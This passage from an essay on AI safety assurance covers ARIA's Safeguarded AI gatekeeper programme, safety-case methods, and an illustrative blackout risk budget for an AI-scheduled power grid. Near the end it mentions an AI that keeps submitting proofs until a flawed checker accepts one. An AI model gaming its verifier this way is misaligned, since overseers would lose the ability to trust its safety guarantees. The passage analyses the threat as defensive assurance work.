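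Another reply is to search less hard. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that nothing pushes it to keep optimising. Suppose the planner accepts the first plan that its model rates as good enough. If one plan in 100 really is good enough, only about one accepted plan in 1,000 relies on a model error. If only one plan in ten million is good enough, accepted plans that are mistaken outnumber good ones by a hundred to one. The reply therefore works well for routine deliveries but badly for problems that people have been unable to solve themselves, such as finding a new drug, where good plans are extremely rare and people have the most reason to want a powerful AI's help.

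## The mix of evidence each side proposes, worked through for one system

Anyone who wants a regulator's permission to run a powerful planner has to make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Proponents, critics and reliability engineers would each put different evidence in it. The proponents' version is the easiest to examine, because a British government agency has paid people to start building it.

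### What the Safeguarded AI programme planned

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The programme grew out of the Open Agency Architecture, a design Dalrymple published in 2022. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a gatekeeper that lets an AI system act only within limits backed by a proof. A specification might cap the probability that the system injures someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing.

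In this plan the world model is the "root of trust" for every proof, so teams of people have to audit it. AI systems would help write it by extracting equations from scientific papers and physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings. They would also clean the data and use measurements of the working system to update the model's probabilities. The plan also included runtime monitors, a backup controller and pessimistic modelling. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are looking for mathematical languages that can "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications.

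Most of this evidence is argument based on settled science, expert audit and measured parameters. Trials entered mainly through the applications. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA asked teams to collect datasets or simulators and to design tests of how well their models predict and their controllers perform.

ARIA also restricted the applications where this evidence would have to work. A suitable application had to be "known in principle", with a scientific consensus behind it and measurements that were not too difficult to take, and its behaviour could not depend too much on starting conditions. Of ARIA's examples, power dispatch and railway signals fit these criteria well, while epidemics and the climate fit less well. By setting these criteria, ARIA largely conceded the critics' point that proof has the best chance where evidence is already plentiful.

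Nine teams took part in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project, SAGEflex, concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect to its power grid. Machine learning could coordinate these devices, but grid operators haven't adopted it because nobody can guarantee that it is safe. The team set out to write safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and a software platform. The results listed in PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* include a method for coordinating many devices within the network's limits. Another team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

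### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million, and moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway.

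ARIA later dropped the second phase of physical applications, which would have paid a few teams to turn their pilots into working products. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because rapid AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. The first-phase projects will run to their planned end, and a few may get extensions. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser.

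In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Energy dispatch is still on its list of possible applications, but the programme ends in 2027. For models of climate, epidemics and economies, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. That is a much weaker goal, because a consistent model can still be wrong.

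In 2024, ARIA left verified software out of its call for applications because AI researchers already thought it possible and valuable. By turning to verified software now, the programme has moved from a question that few people thought it could answer to one that looks more tractable. As a result, its main planned test of a world model on a physical system will not take place in its original form. The change isn't evidence against world models, because nobody at ARIA tried to validate one and failed.

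The new call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), explains why software is a better target. In what ARIA calls "pure cyber" attacks, the attacker can only send bits through wires, so engineers can in principle describe everything an attacker might do. The category excludes tricking staff, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers' products and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks. The other obstacle has been the labor that proofs require, as verifying the seL4 kernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. ARIA expects AI to speed up the search for proofs, while a small program checks that they are valid.

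Even here, ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the threat description may omit real attacks, and that trusted components may rest on assumptions that fail in use. Each eight-week cycle therefore includes a week in which an independent team, with full access to the developers' work, tries to break the verified system. This provides useful evidence that proofs and failure counts don't, but a week without a successful attack doesn't give a failure rate.

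### Recording doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, Assurance 2.0, makes the search for such weaknesses part of the argument. A case consists of claims, the arguments for them and the evidence that supports them. At each step, the developers and reviewers look for defeaters, specific reasons the step might be wrong. For a power grid, one defeater might be that all the sensors get their time from the same faulty clock.

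The developers record every defeater and how they handled it. They may refute it with evidence or change the system so that it no longer applies. If they can do neither, they list it as a residual doubt and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence to be "indefeasible", meaning that people have examined the case so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. In their 2024 paper on confidence, they assess a case by its logic, its probabilities, the challenges it has survived and its residual risks. A proof would make one branch of such a case very strong, and most of the defeaters would then concern the world model.

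Two of their other papers apply this thinking to AI. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any critical component, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can assure. That should be easier for a power grid than for a self-driving car, since meters measure voltage and current directly. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they worry that safety frameworks for AI define the system too narrowly, and that methods good enough for everyday software don't provide the confidence that critical systems need.

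### Threats first, and learned models

Hatfield-Dodds would begin the case with a list of threats. *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality, and describes each gap between them as a substantial difficulty. A proof closes only one of these gaps. The Hypothesis testing tool checks programs directly against properties, without a specification.

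Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software as one part of a portfolio, so ARIA's new projects are closer to this view than the original programme was. But Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software can replace general AI, because ordinary programs won't beat machine learning at what it does best, and a tool that recommends actions becomes an agent once someone adds a loop that carries out its advice. Even with verified firewalls, someone would still have to deal with the risks of the AI that schedules the grid.

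Two proposals from 2026 concern world models learned from data. Zou, at the University of York, argues that these models are built to predict, while a safety case needs a model with explicit assumptions, limits and causal relationships. Grid records show why causes matter. Suppose operators always reduce the load on a line when it begins to overheat. The records will then contain few failures of heavily loaded lines, and a model trained on those records may treat heavy loads as safe. A scheduler that relied on this model would stop reducing the load, and the lines would fail. Zou proposes Structural Causal World Models to support reasoning about safety throughout a system's life.

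The other proposal, Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, would require whoever deploys a system to establish that its learned environment is valid for the intended use before anyone relies on it, because a flaw can spread to every system trained or certified in that environment. A system trained in simulation would also need real-world tests and have to behave safely in conditions that the simulation left out. Operators would keep time-stamped records of what the system perceived, inferred and did, and protect the learned environment against tampering.

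Both proposals would have caught some of the failures described earlier, such as the simulated Doom monsters that stopped throwing fireballs, but neither specifies how much evidence is enough. The Stanford proposal offers questions instead of fixed rules because the science of evaluating these models is incomplete. That is sensible, but it doesn't help an owner who has to support a claim about a particular failure rate.

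### A risk budget for a power grid

Suppose an AI schedules a regional grid that supplies about 10 gigawatts. Every five minutes it proposes how much each power station should generate and each battery should store, and attaches a proof. A verified gate accepts the schedule only if the proof shows that, in the world model, supply will meet demand and nothing will be overloaded, even if any one major piece of equipment fails. Otherwise a conventional program makes the schedule.

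The budget counts large blackouts that occur under an accepted schedule. To be ultra-reliable, the system must have fewer than one such blackout per ten million hours, or 100 per billion hours. All the figures are illustrative.

| What goes wrong | Blackouts per billion hours | What can be counted | What must be argued | What margin buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof checker is wrong | 1 | Disagreements between two checkers | That the AI's search won't find a flaw in the checker | Nothing |
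| Equipment leaves its rated range | 11 | Failures across many grids | That linked failures seldom spread | A lot, if lines carry less than their rated load |
| Demand leaves the modelled range | 17 | Years of meter readings | That future demand will resemble past demand | A lot, but reserve power is expensive |
| Sensor data are false | 20 | Accidental faults | How often attackers will try and succeed | Protection against small errors |
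| Something happens for which the model has no variable | 1,000 | Past surprises | That future surprises will be no worse | Something, if the cause acts through a modelled quantity |
| Total | 1,049 | | | |

The first entry assumes a one in 10,000 chance that the checker has a dangerous flaw, and that such a flaw would cause a blackout once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can't build in a margin against a false proof, but they can add a second checker written by other people.

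For the second, suppose the grid has 1,000 major lines and transformers, and each fails once a century. That makes ten failures a year, and the model covers any single failure. If one failure in 100 brings down a second item, perhaps in the same storm, the grid has one such pair of failures every ten years. The entry is based on the assumption that one pair in 1,000 causes a blackout. A hundred grids would record about 100 pairs in ten years. Even if none of them spread, the zero-failure rule would only support an upper limit of about 3% on the share that cause a blackout. The rest of the evidence has to come from power-flow calculations, which use very well-tested physics.

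The third entry starts from 20 years of readings in which demand never left the modelled range. These readings support a claim of at most one departure in about 58,000 hours, and the entry assumes that reserves and automatic disconnections deal with all but one in 1,000 departures. Widening the range by 1% of demand requires another 100 megawatts of reserve, which at £5 per megawatt for each hour costs about £4.4 million a year. But the old readings may be a poor guide to future demand. If 100,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each respond to the same price signal, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, or 7%. Systems like the one SAGEflex is studying would control these devices, so the scheduler could change the demand that its model describes.

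Accidents and attacks each contribute half of the fourth entry. An undetected false reading occurs once in 100,000 hours and causes a blackout one time in 1,000, while a serious attack occurs once in a million hours and succeeds one time in 100. Engineers can catch many faults by checking that the power flowing into a junction equals the power flowing out. An intruder can pass that check by changing several readings consistently, and the resulting error can be far larger than any margin.

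The fifth entry covers events such as the solar storm of March 1989, which drove currents into Quebec's grid and left the province without power for about nine hours. Suppose 100 comparable grids had 44 large blackouts in 50 years from causes their operators' models left out. Those grids ran for about 44 million hours in total, so the rate is about one blackout per million hours.

This line makes up 95% of the total, so reducing the other four to zero would hardly change the result. Those four add up to 49, less than half of what an ultra-reliable system may have. The proof is still worth having. If the AI without the gate would cause a blackout with one schedule in a million, the gate prevents 12,000 blackouts per billion hours, which lowers the total from about 13,000 to 1,049.

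Proponents would dispute the fifth entry. If the specification compares the AI with doing nothing, a solar storm that would have blacked out the grid anyway doesn't count against the AI. Engineers also add a variable to the model after each surprise, so surprises may be rarer in future than they were in the past. Both points are reasonable, but if together they halved the entry, the total would still be 549.

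ARIA would probably put a much higher number on the fourth line, since it expects AI to create more attackers and make them more capable. If serious attacks came 100 times as often, they would cause 1,000 blackouts per billion hours, the same number as in the fifth line. ARIA's move to cybersecurity makes sense on that assumption. But if pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the risk here, as they do of the cost worldwide, perfect firewalls would prevent only 300 to 400 of those 1,000 blackouts.

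Critics would attack the first entry, because an AI that keeps submitting proofs until the checker accepts one is also searching for flaws in the checker. If a flawed checker would lead to a blackout every 100 hours, the entry rises from 1 to 1,000. ARIA's answer is to keep the checker small and verify it as well. The critics' objection to the fifth entry is harder to answer. The 44 past blackouts happened on grids run in the old way, and a scheduler that searches for the cheapest plan may run the equipment closer to limits that the model leaves out. Hatfield-Dodds's approach would start with the fifth entry and ask what would stop each threat. Some answers would be simple devices, such as relays that disconnect an overloaded line whatever the AI has scheduled.

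Reliability engineers would add a sixth line for doubt about the budget itself. If there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and such a mistake would cause one blackout every 10,000 hours, the sixth line is also 1,000. Conservative Bayesian inference could use a clean operating record to reduce the first line, because a checker may well be perfect. It would reduce the fifth line much less, and the engineers would want a backup there.

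Suppose the backup splits the grid into self-sufficient islands when the frequency of the current falls too fast, whatever the cause. Engineers replay the 44 blackouts in a simulator, and the backup prevents all of them. By the zero-failure rule, its chance of failing could still be as high as 6.6%. In the original five-line budget, the fifth entry falls to 66 and the total to 115, just above the limit. The engineers could build the simulator only because the 44 causes are now known, so a new kind of surprise might defeat the islands as well. Even if the islands could handle new surprises, the claim would need 15 more cases, for a total of 59, and at the historical rate those would take another 17 years to occur across the 100 grids.
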